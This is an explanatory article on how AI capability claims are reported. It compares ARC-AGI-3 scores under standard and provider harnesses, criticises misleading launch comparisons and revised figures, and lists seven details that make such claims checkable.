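ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory. The figures for the newest models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

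| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, although only Astra has a reported perfect score. The harness can also matter more than how long a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Strands Agents reports that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

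Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The adapter is closer to what customers use, and OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target these games. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

OpenAI's launch table misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, achieved with the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

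ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### How descriptions outgrow results

It is easy to quote a time horizon without its success rate. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that AI had gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take "more than an hour", but didn't mention how often AI succeeded at them. A reader will probably assume "nearly always", although METR's usual figure is for a 50% success rate. The length of the task can then be mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone, so that a 40-hour horizon seems to mean a week of independent work.

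People similarly mistake running time for productivity. Fortune, for example, described OpenAI's agent-workdays, which measure running time, as days of research output. This mistake is easy to make because people think of a workday as an amount of work.

Companies also present their best results in a way that makes them look typical. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort level. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort level, so a customer who chooses a lower level may get a much weaker agent. OpenAI also showed reporters a video of Astra formatting a contract and booking a tennis court, but one video can't establish how often the agent succeeds at such tasks.

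Some published scores changed after the launch. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

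### Forecasts that were too cautious

Some company statements did not exaggerate. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI called AI systems "spikey", with serious weaknesses, and expected them to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast was far too cautious for mathematics, where agents found the Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the post. It has been more accurate for laboratory science, where people still have to run most of the experiments.

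ARC Prize's forecast was also too cautious. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI solved. In spring 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. By September, Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that its hypothesis had been wrong for frontier models.

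The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, made a prediction on the day of Astra's launch that has held up better. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and thought it would perform best where answers can be verified. The autumn's mathematical results and Epoch AI's failed attempts to automate its own jobs fit this prediction.

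### Details that make a claim checkable

A capability claim needs seven details before anyone can check it. Earlier results show that leaving out any one of them can change the conclusion.

| Detail | What to state | Example of the difference it makes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | What the agent had to deliver, and whether the answer was already public | GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval but completed 2.5% of freelance projects |
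| Human comparison | Who the people were, and what time and tools they had | Experts averaged 65% on GPQA, but non-experts with web access got 34% |
| Success rate | The share of tasks completed, and whether partial work counts | GPT-5.5 earned 65% of the points on one group of tasks but fully completed 38% |
| Number of attempts | How many tasks and runs there were, including failures | OpenAI's 372 mathematical results came from about 4,000 problems |
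| Help given | The harness, tools, hints and human interventions | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Cost | The cost of every attempt, including the failures | OpenAI's $2,000 estimate for ten proofs covered only the problems the model solved |
| Grader | Who or what judged the work, and any stake in the result | An automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's freelance projects, but people accepted 15 |

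A short claim can still state the model, its tools, the number of runs, the cost and how the answers were checked. For example, GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web search and no hints, solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems in one run each, for a total of $116. Chandra and colleagues checked its answers against solutions from specialists, who estimated that a world expert would typically need up to about a day per problem.
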